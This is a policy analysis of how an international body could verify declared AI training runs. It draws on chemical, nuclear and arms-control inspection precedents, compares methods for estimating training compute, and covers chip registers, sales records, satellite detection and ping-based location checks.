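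Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. States report production of these chemicals only in broad ranges, such as 30 to 200 tonnes or 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Routine inspections begin at 200 tonnes, a boundary between two ranges, so inspectors can tell whether a site qualifies for inspection without learning its exact output, which might be useful to a competitor.

Inspectors use a plant's records to check that the quantities in its Schedule 2 declaration are right and that nobody has diverted the declared chemicals to another purpose. They also take samples to look for undeclared chemicals. Inspectors can't examine everything, so the OPCW chooses sites so that the timing of inspections is unpredictable, with at most two routine visits to a site in a year.

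The check on Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, is even stronger. A state may make small amounts for purposes such as medical research and defence, mainly at a single declared facility. The Convention limits the size of the reaction vessels there, and inspectors measure them during the first inspection. Vessel size therefore limits how much the facility could make, whatever its records show. A count of AI chips provides a similar check, since a given number of chips can perform only so many operations in 90 days.

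The Convention also avoids a weakness of the abandoned American proposal for quarterly reports, which would have let a company plan and start a run between filing dates. States declare the coming year's Schedule 2 activities 60 days before the year begins, and must declare any they plan later at least five days before they start.

New START, which expired in February 2026, dealt mostly with counting objects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, the two sides kept a database of the numbers, types and locations of the weapons it limited. Each missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier. The database was updated every six months, and notifications kept it current in between. The Department of Defense format for reporting a change has fields for the identifiers, the facility's name and coordinates, the new total and the date. Russia also had to give 48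 hours' notice before a missile left its factory, so that American satellites could watch it leave.

Inspectors checked the identifiers at the bases and then the most important number, the warheads on a missile. Each side could make ten short-notice visits a year to bases with deployed launchers, choose one missile on each visit and count its warheads (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New START Fact Sheet*, 2017). If a state had put extra warheads on a fifth of its missiles, ten random counts would have had about an 89% chance of finding at least one of them. If it had cheated on only one missile in a hundred, the chance would have been about 10%, but cheating on that scale would hardly have changed the military balance. Sampling is enough when a small violation does little harm. A treaty against dangerous AI could rely on it less, because a single hidden run might be the whole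 violation.

Nuclear safeguards work more like bookkeeping. A state with a comprehensive agreement gives the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material, and then reports changes and periodic stocktakes for each accounting area. For each period, inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result should be zero, but it rarely is, because scales have errors and material sticks to the inside of pipes. The agency therefore uses statistics to judge whether a discrepancy is too large to have an innocent explanation. Its inspectors audit the books, count and weigh containers, and sample their contents. They also use seals and cameras to check that nothing moves between visits. Scher and colleagues quote agency figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities around the world.

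The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Since 1987 its members have exchanged yearly forms on matters such as high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks and, in a later addition, past weapons programmes, but nobody has a mandate to check the answers. In most years, fewer than half of the members filed a form. The Soviet Union filed its first forms while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. Negotiations on a system of inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The forms still help governments that want to be open with each other, and an AI treaty that consisted only of Belfield's eight items would probably work in much the same way.

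### Syria and South Africa

Two states that had to declare the remains of secret weapons programmes show how much depends on their records and co-operation.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The last of this material left the country in June 2014, and contractors had destroyed all of it by January 2016. The process worked well as a check on the listed stocks.

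Syria's declaration was incomplete. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a team to resolve gaps and inconsistencies in it. Syria added a facility for ricin, a plant poison, that year, and by mid-2021 it had amended the declaration 17 times. Inspectors' samples contained traces of agents that Syria had not declared, and Syria produced few original documents to explain them. In April 2017, more than a year after the declared stocks had been destroyed, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that there were more than 100 suspected sites, several times the number in the declaration.

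Any declaration system has to allow amendments, because honest people find mistakes. The OPCW text requires states to report weapons that they discover later. But a dishonest state can use amendments to admit only what inspectors have already found. An AI verifier should therefore keep every version of a declaration and note what prompted each change. A correction to the compute total gives the verifier some reason for trust if the developer makes it before anyone asks, but some reason for distrust if it comes a week after the verifier obtains the electricity bills.

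South Africa's case went much better. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and sent the IAEA its initial report that October. It listed its nuclear material in the report but did not explain that some of it had come from bombs. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear devices and taken them apart before joining the treaty.

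The IAEA had to establish whether South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium, the material in those devices. The plant that enriched the uranium had closed in 1990, so inspectors could not watch it run. They used its old operating and accounting records to calculate how much it could have produced, and compared the result with the declared stock. Their first calculations left an apparent discrepancy. After further work, the agency's Director General reported in September 1993 that the amounts the plant could have produced were consistent with the declaration. South Africa had helped by keeping detailed records and offering inspectors access to any site within reason. Even so, the agency did not reach the broader conclusion until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

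### Counting objects and reconstructing a computation

The comparison between AI and arms control works best for chips. Like a missile, a chip is a physical object with a location and a serial number, and it exists until someone destroys it. An inspector can choose a rack at random and compare its chips with the register. The register in the draft by Scher and colleagues closely follows New START in this respect, but it would have to cover far more objects. The specimen's single site has 100,000 chips, while New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

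A training run leaves no physical object to count when it ends. The specimen's 100,000 chips would look the same after 90 days of declared training, two secret runs or three months of idleness. The traces that remain are mostly digital: the weights, checkpoints and logs. A developer can copy or delete these far more easily than a state can move a missile, and whoever writes a false declaration may also control the logs.

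South Africa's uranium production was also over by the time inspectors checked it, but they had physical material to check. All the uranium that entered the plant had to leave as product or waste, or remain inside, so a false production record would have had to agree with material that inspectors could weigh. Compute accounting applies the same idea to chip-hours, but a used chip-hour leaves no waste to weigh, so the verifier has to rely on meters and records made during the run. Daily commitments make those records harder to falsify, because the developer would have to plan a consistent lie from the start, whereas a developer that hands over its records only at the end has had 90 days to edit them.

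Nuclear tests may be a better comparison, since a test, like a training run, is an event. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits, capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. A large explosion sends seismic waves across borders, where other countries can measure them without permission. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about how to calculate an explosion's size from those waves. They signed the treaty in 1974, but it entered into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on measurements at the test sites. A data centre's electricity use and heat are much less informative than seismic waves, because they can show that the machines were busy but reveal little about what the machines were computing.

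Partial re-execution, in which a verifier repeats part of a training run, would give AI verifiers a check that no earlier inspectors had. Inspectors in South Africa, for example, could not have asked the country to enrich its uranium a second time. Re-execution works only if the developer has kept the data, the code and the checkpoints from the start and end of the repeated part. Before the first declared run begins, an agreement would therefore have to specify which records developers must keep and for how long.

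## What does the compute total reveal and how can it be checked?

Developers calculate the number of operations in a large training run rather than counting them one by one. They can do this from the machines they used or from the model and its data. If a declaration includes the inputs to both calculations, a verifier can repeat them and compare the results.

### Two ways to calculate the total

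The hardware method multiplies four figures:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × seconds of use × utilisation

Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so the specimen's total is 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.78 × 10⁶ × 0.4, or 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The architecture method needs two figures and a constant:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For the specimen this is 6 × 10¹² × 5.2 × 10¹³, which also comes to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

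The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per active parameter for each token. To process a token and produce a prediction, the model multiplies each active parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to reduce the prediction's error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. Each parameter needs one multiplication and addition to calculate how it should change, and another to pass the error back to the previous layer. These four operations bring the total to six.

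The formula leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text, because the amount depends on the text's length. This usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of training on passages of 131,000. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. The error would be larger if developers did most of their training on very long texts.

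Wrong inputs cause much larger errors. If the specimen were a mixture-of-experts model with 10¹³ parameters in total, and its developer used that number instead of the 10¹² active parameters, the compute total would be ten times too high. The token count has to include repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) includes a worked example of a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. Entering 61 billion as the token count would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

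### How closely the two answers should agree

The specimen's two totals agree because its figures are invented, but real ones are further apart. Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Earlier work they cite, in which researchers had to guess some of the inputs, found differences of up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators apply the threshold to their geometric mean (the square root of their product).

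They also suggest treating a gap of more than ten times as evidence that something is wrong, but this cutoff is too generous. Suppose the specimen's developer gave an honest hardware estimate of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and understated the architecture estimate tenfold. The geometric mean would be 0.98 × 10²⁶, just below a threshold of 10²⁶, and the gap would not be large enough to count as evidence of a problem. Since honest estimates rarely differ by more than a factor of two, a verifier could reasonably start asking questions when the gap reaches about that size.

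Utilisation is the weakest input to the hardware method. A verifier can look up a chip's peak speed in its datasheet, and suppliers or cloud companies may confirm the number of chips and the dates, but utilisation usually comes from the developer alone. Erben and colleagues put the normal range for language models at 20 to 60%. For the specimen, that range gives a total between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The verifier can therefore conclude that the run passed 10²⁶ without relying on the developer's figure of 40%, because utilisation would have had to be below 13% for the total to be lower. For a cluster a third of the size, the total would be between 0.5 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁶, and the verifier would need evidence of the real utilisation to tell whether the run passed 10²⁶.

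Comparing the two methods is a good way to find mistakes, but a dishonest developer can defeat it by making the inputs match. Erben and colleagues judge the comparison highly feasible in the EU, where the Commission can already demand the inputs, but they concede that it would not expose fraudulent reports. To detect fraud, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

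Without such access, the verifier can look for figures that don't come from the developer. It can estimate chip-hours from the energy the run consumed, or ask the cloud company for its billing and performance data. Those data set an upper limit on the run's compute, because the customer may have left chips idle or used them for something else. They are less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would often need another government's help to get the records.

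Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works whatever training technique the developer used, and reveals less than a parameter count and a dataset size. They would accept averages for the whole cluster in place of a log for each chip. Individual logs would be unwieldy, since in a cluster of 100,000 chips, the size given in the specimen, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes.

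### What the Commission wants counted

A correctly calculated total can still omit much of the compute used to develop a model. The EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold applies to cumulative compute, a term the Commission interprets in its guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under them, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

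| Count | Leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-team tests |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training any existing weights merged into the model | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one |
| Any other compute that directly updates the parameters | Training helper models, such as reward models that score answers |
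| | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Synthetic data is material that AI models generate for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer could not have picked the best 10 without making the rest. Erben and colleagues would have left out synthetic data that other models could reuse, since it resembles any other dataset and it is hard to tell which model produced it. They acknowledge that the Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute should be counted.

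The exclusion for parent models has a larger effect on what the total means. A company could use 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model that it keeps in-house, train a much smaller model on its outputs, and release only the small one. The small model's total would include the compute used to generate those outputs, but not the 10²⁷ FLOP that their quality depends on.

Developers may use any estimation method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers may have to file before training is complete.

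For the specimen, a 30% margin is 0.93 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost as much as a whole run of 10²⁶, so the true total could be anywhere from 2.2 × 10²⁶ to 4.0 × 10²⁶. Any total in that range is far above the EU's threshold, since the declared total is 31 times the threshold. But the margin matters a lot to a verifier using the total for compute accounting, because 30% of the run equals 27 days of work by the entire cluster. It can also matter when a developer is near a threshold. Under a 10²⁶ rule with the same tolerance, a developer could use 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, report 0.8 × 10²⁶, and still meet the standard of accuracy.

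A forecast needs a margin of this size, but a report filed after the run probably doesn't. By then the developer knows how many chips ran and for how long, and Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to keep careful records of such an expensive run. Even frequent breakdowns add little error to those records. Hardware failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but this reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

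### What the declaration must say about the number

Two honest developers could train the same model on the same machines and declare quite different totals if the form left some choices to them. The table shows how much those choices affect the specimen's figure.

| Choice | One reading | The other reading |
|---|---|---|
| A multiplication plus an addition is two operations, or one | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
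| The 40% is a share of the chip's 16-bit peak, or of its 8-bit peak | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| The developer leaves out repeated calculations, or includes them | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 × 10²⁶ |
| The developer includes 15 days of discarded training, or leaves them out | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |

The second row concerns number format. Chips can work with numbers stored in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8 bits, and halving the bits typically doubles the peak speed. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its format. Erben and colleagues support this because, for the same number of operations, the format makes little difference to the finished model. The verifier still needs to know the format, because a utilisation of 40% is meaningless without the peak speed it refers to. If a developer ran different formats at once and cannot separate them, Erben and colleagues would use the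 peak speed of the smallest format, a cautious choice because it overstates the total.

The third row comes from the way developers often save memory, by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when the backward pass needs them. A developer who did this throughout would repeat the whole forward pass, using about eight operations per parameter per token instead of the formula's six. That increase of a third exceeds the Commission's tolerance.

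To account for failed runs, a declaration should give both the compute that shaped the model and the total compute the cluster used under the run's name. Suppose the specimen's developer found a fault on day 60 and restarted from a checkpoint saved on day 45. The 15 lost days added nothing to the model, so it makes sense to leave them out of the total that counts towards a threshold. But the chips still did that work, and if the declaration left it out entirely, a verifier trying to account for every chip-hour would find 36 million missing.

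The architecture method works worst for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. The formula counts the compute used for learning but not for the attempts. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system trained entirely on games against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues report that it took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only 10¹¹ to train on it, so the formula would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

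The imbalance is smaller for language models, but the same problem arises. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If a model generated ten tokens for every one it later learned from, it would use 20 operations per active parameter on generation and 6 on learning, so the formula would count less than a quarter of the total. Chips also tend to run at much lower utilisation when generating text, so a single utilisation figure for the whole run would be misleading too.

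Post-training used to take a small share of a model's compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. But the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of its compute budget for R1, a model released in January 2025, on post-training to improve its reasoning. A developer should therefore report chips, hours, utilisation and tokens separately for each phase, and include the tokens that the model generated for its own training. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless a regulator asks for them. In the specimen declaration, this exemption could cover up to 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about six times the EU's threshold.

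### Compute as a proxy for capability

Once the verifier has a total it trusts, it knows whether the run crossed a threshold. It can also roughly predict how capable the model will be, though the accuracy of such predictions is disputed. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy but uses it because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

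*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for the link between compute and performance. It analyses 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times more compute was associated with an improvement that would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. For the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance.

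The link between compute and scores is much weaker away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the variation in scores. Even after Mertens and colleagues allowed for the developer and the release period, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

That spread makes it harder to catch false declarations by looking for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute, as Erben and colleagues propose. If the specimen's developer declared 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 3.1 × 10²⁶, the model would appear 3.4 times more efficient than it was. That would not stand out, because efficiency varies by a factor of 41 among models whose compute is declared accurately. The check would catch a developer who understated compute by a factor of 100.

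Sceptics also point out that the relationship between compute and risk changes quickly. The researcher Sara Hooker, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship is uncertain and any number written into law will soon be out of date.

 

Hooker objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so any number written into law will soon be out of date.

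Better algorithms are one reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of three to 60. If the specimen's developer needed 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, a rival could match the model with less than 10²⁶ in about a year if the yearly factor is three, or in little more than three months if it is 60. The fall has been steepest for modest abilities. Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold drop among major developers in the compute needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro.

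*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. This estimate relies partly on extrapolation. If it is right, developers with small budgets gain less from new algorithms than the headline rates of progress suggest, and low-compute runs are less of a threat. The finding concerns pre-training, though, so it is weak evidence about the newer gains from reinforcement learning.

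The other reason is that a model can reach better answers by computing more when it is used, by reasoning at length or making many attempts, and the training total does not include that work. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that computes heavily during use. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They rated GPT-4.5, OpenAI's very large model of early 2025, below o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. The gap equalled about four months of progress at the frontier.

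This substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model of GPT-4's level might gain little from 100,000 times more computation per answer because its performance plateaus, although laboratories are quickly finding ways to raise that plateau. The paper suggests keeping the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long computation during use. To support that rule, a declaration could include one extra question about whether the model had this kind of post-training.

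*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) would go further and score a model by adding the logarithms of its training compute and its compute during use, each with its own weight. With equal weights, a model with a hundredth of the training compute would need a hundred times as much compute during use to get the same score. If compute during use had half the weight, the model would need ten thousand times as much. But nobody has settled the weights, and a developer filing a declaration does not know how much compute its customers will pay for.

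How much these objections matter depends on what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues want it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and they recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. Efficiency gains do little harm to that aim as long as leading developers keep using the compute they save for larger runs. A regulator can use its separate power to designate smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. *The Closing Window* focuses on stopping anyone from reaching a particular dangerous ability, which requires lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, until the runs are too small to monitor.

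The compute total is less disputed as a reason to look more closely at a model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) defends thresholds as an easy, imperfect way to identify models that deserve more attention, and *Beyond Training* criticizes them but still recommends them as a first screen. A high total is a good reason to test a model, but a low one is weak evidence that the model is harmless, especially if its developer used a larger model to teach it or trained it to reason at length.

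### What the figure gives away

A competitor can use a compute total to estimate what the developer spent. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put the specimen run at about $220 million. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, it would cost about $430 million. Neither figure includes salaries or experiments, but a competitor or an investor would value knowing a model's cost to within a factor of two.

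The total also gives a rough idea of how good an unreleased model will be. Anyone who also knows the size of the cluster and the length of the run can work out the utilisation, which measures how well the company's engineers use their machines. Once the model is on sale, its test scores and its compute together show how efficient the company's methods are. These are commercial secrets, but most of the damage comes from giving a precise figure and from releasing it early. A verifier can receive the total to two significant figures before the run and publish only a broad range, such as 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, after the model is public.

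## What do hardware, location and dates add?

A verifier can inspect the machines used for a training run, but not the compute total itself. If a declaration gives the chip model, the number of chips, their address and the dates of the run, the verifier can calculate the most computation the run could have used without relying on what the developer says about utilisation.

For the specimen, 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The declared 3.1 × 10²⁶ is well below that ceiling, as it should be. A ceiling is most useful to a developer who wants to prove that a run was small. To prove from hardware and dates alone that a run stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP, the specimen's developer would have to show that the cluster ran for less than about 12 days, or that a 90-day run used fewer than about 12,900 chips. For anything larger, the verifier also needs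 evidence of utilisation.

Electricity bills provide a second check, from a company that usually has no stake in the result. A site drawing 140 MW for 90 days uses about 300 GWh. Parshall's estimates imply 1.3 to 2.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, so a 300 GWh bill would fit anything from about 144 million to 233 million chip-hours. That range includes the specimen's 216 million, but it also includes many false figures. It narrows a good deal if the developer also declares how much of the power goes to cooling, or if the verifier reads meters on the rows of servers instead of the site's main meter.

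### Counting the chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an inspector would count chips that American companies have sold abroad. The owner first supplies a map of the racks, the delivery records and an inventory with serial numbers. The inspector then visits, picks chips at random and compares their numbers with the inventory. The sample can be small. If 5,000 of the specimen's 100,000 chips were missing, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 1,000 were missing, the same chance would require 300 checks.

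An inspector of training runs should pick chips in the building and look up their serial numbers in the register. Export officials do the reverse because they fear that chips have left the building, but a developer hiding part of its training would want more chips there than it declared. Suppose the specimen's site really held 130,000 chips, enough for a second run of 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 90 days. An inspector working from the register would find every chip on it and miss the undeclared ones. An inspector who picked racks at random and looked up their serial numbers would have about a 95% chance of finding an undeclared chip within a dozen checks. This only works if the inspector can enter every room, including those the developer says are empty or belong to another customer.

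Inspectors also have to check that the chips they count are real. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for the missing servers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present, looking for tampered labels and testing whether the equipment works.

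A chip count holds only for the day of the visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors install security cameras after the count, mainly to make sure that declared chips are not moved. Avellar and Grunewald also consider replacing visits with video tours, but rate these as less effective because an owner could stage the scene or show the inspector synthetic video.

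### Sales records

Suppliers' records can show that a developer left chips off its declaration. If a supplier delivered 150,000 chips to a company that declares 100,000, the verifier can ask about the other 50,000.

These records cover most of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in existence to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for ten clusters the size of the specimen's.

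Records of who holds a chip are weakest when it changes hands several times. It may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and any of them can forge a document. Avellar and Grunewald give document checks their lowest rating for effectiveness. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct the route after the chips arrive. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China, partly through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

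So sales records are good evidence about a large company that buys directly from the maker, but poor evidence about anyone who buys through intermediaries. A treaty could improve the records for new chips by having them counted at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Factory counts would not cover the millions of chips already sold.

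### What a site looks like from outside

A verifier who has a site's address can compare its buildings, cooling equipment and power supply with the declared number of chips. If the specimen's site had cooling for 250 MW, for example, the verifier would want to know what the other 110 MW was for.

Finding an undeclared site is harder, and *How to Catch a GPU* examines how the outward signs fade as a facility shrinks. The last column of the table below adds the time each facility would take to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

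| Size in H100 chips | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on a small building | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection by satellite at about 10 MW. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower makes such a building stand out. The direct evidence for the limit is rather thin, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. In it, software built by the researcher Joshua Clymer to recognise data centres in satellite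 pictures found every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it. They also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records are also limited as evidence of AI training. Training draws a high, steady load day and night, unlike an office, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some drawing up to 500 MW. A steady 10 MW load is therefore a reason to visit a site, but it doesn't show that the site is training AI.

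All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. A secret site of 10,000 chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP in less than ten months.

Public data on declared or openly operated sites are less complete than the ownership figures suggest. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which combines permits, company documents and satellite pictures, gives locations for only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips. Epoch looked only for the largest and most visible facilities, so a government with legal powers could find far more. For most chips, the public can learn the owner but not the address, so an address on a declaration would be new information.

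### Location signals from the chips

A chip can also help to prove its location. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond must be within 100 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore recommends this method over GPS, which is more precise but easier to fake.

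The weak point is the chip's key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* points out that someone who extracted it could put another device near the trusted server to answer in the chip's place.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose work Tavenner describes, compared five kinds of location check. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them. CSET found mail-in inspections insufficiently secure, but Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective a method in which the owner must send back a randomly chosen chip at short notice.

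CSET's cost comparison is about smuggling, where officials must track chips sold to many customers. A training-run verifier with one site to check can instead cover all 100,000 chips in the specimen in a single visit. The verifier also needs more precise locations than officials tracking smuggled chips do. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy of ping-based checks at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to show which country a chip is in but not to distinguish two data centres in the same industrial district.

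Companies have begun to use such tools. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and Voltgrid News reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the tool, but did not say when. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two recent chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so it would not cover a cluster of H100s. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory checks, says that prototypes already work on H100s. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to guard its own TPUs against theft.

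American law does not yet require any of this. In May 2025, eight members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make chip makers include location checks in the chips they export (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). In November 2026 Congress was still considering it for the annual defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a security mechanism, which could be a ping-based check or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman objects that audits at regular intervals give an owner time to move chips beforehand. The same objection applies to inspections of a declared training site.

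The industry's doubts about the bill's requirements are hard to credit where the chips' owner co-operates, because a commercial product already runs on 100,000 chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). It is much less certain that the checks would still work if a hostile state had the chips in its own laboratory.

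A location signal can confirm that the chips listed in a declaration are near the listed address, but not that they took part in the run, because even a precise location doesn't show what a chip is doing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location signal also gives no information about chips that aren't on the list.

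### Runs spread over several sites

The specimen has one site, but several leading developers already train a single model across multiple sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites GPT-4.5 as an example. It explains that the largest runs need well over 100 MW and may need 5 GW by 2030, and that so much power is hard to get in one place.

A declaration for such a run has to list every site, with its owner, chip models, chip count, power capacity, and own start and end dates. Separate dates matter because sites may join late. Suppose the specimen's chips were split across three sites of 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000, and the smallest joined halfway through the run. The ceiling would fall from 7.8 × 10²⁶ to 7.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and an inspector who visited the smallest site in the first month would know not to expect any training there. If the developer instead spread the chips over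 20 sites of 5,000, each would draw about 7 MW, which is too little for satellites to reliably detect the data centres, so the verifier would depend on the list.

The declaration should also state which sites exchange data, at what speed, and who operates the links between them. Fast links allow several buildings to work as one machine, so the verifier should count their chips together when applying a threshold. The company that leases out the fibre can confirm that a fast link exists.

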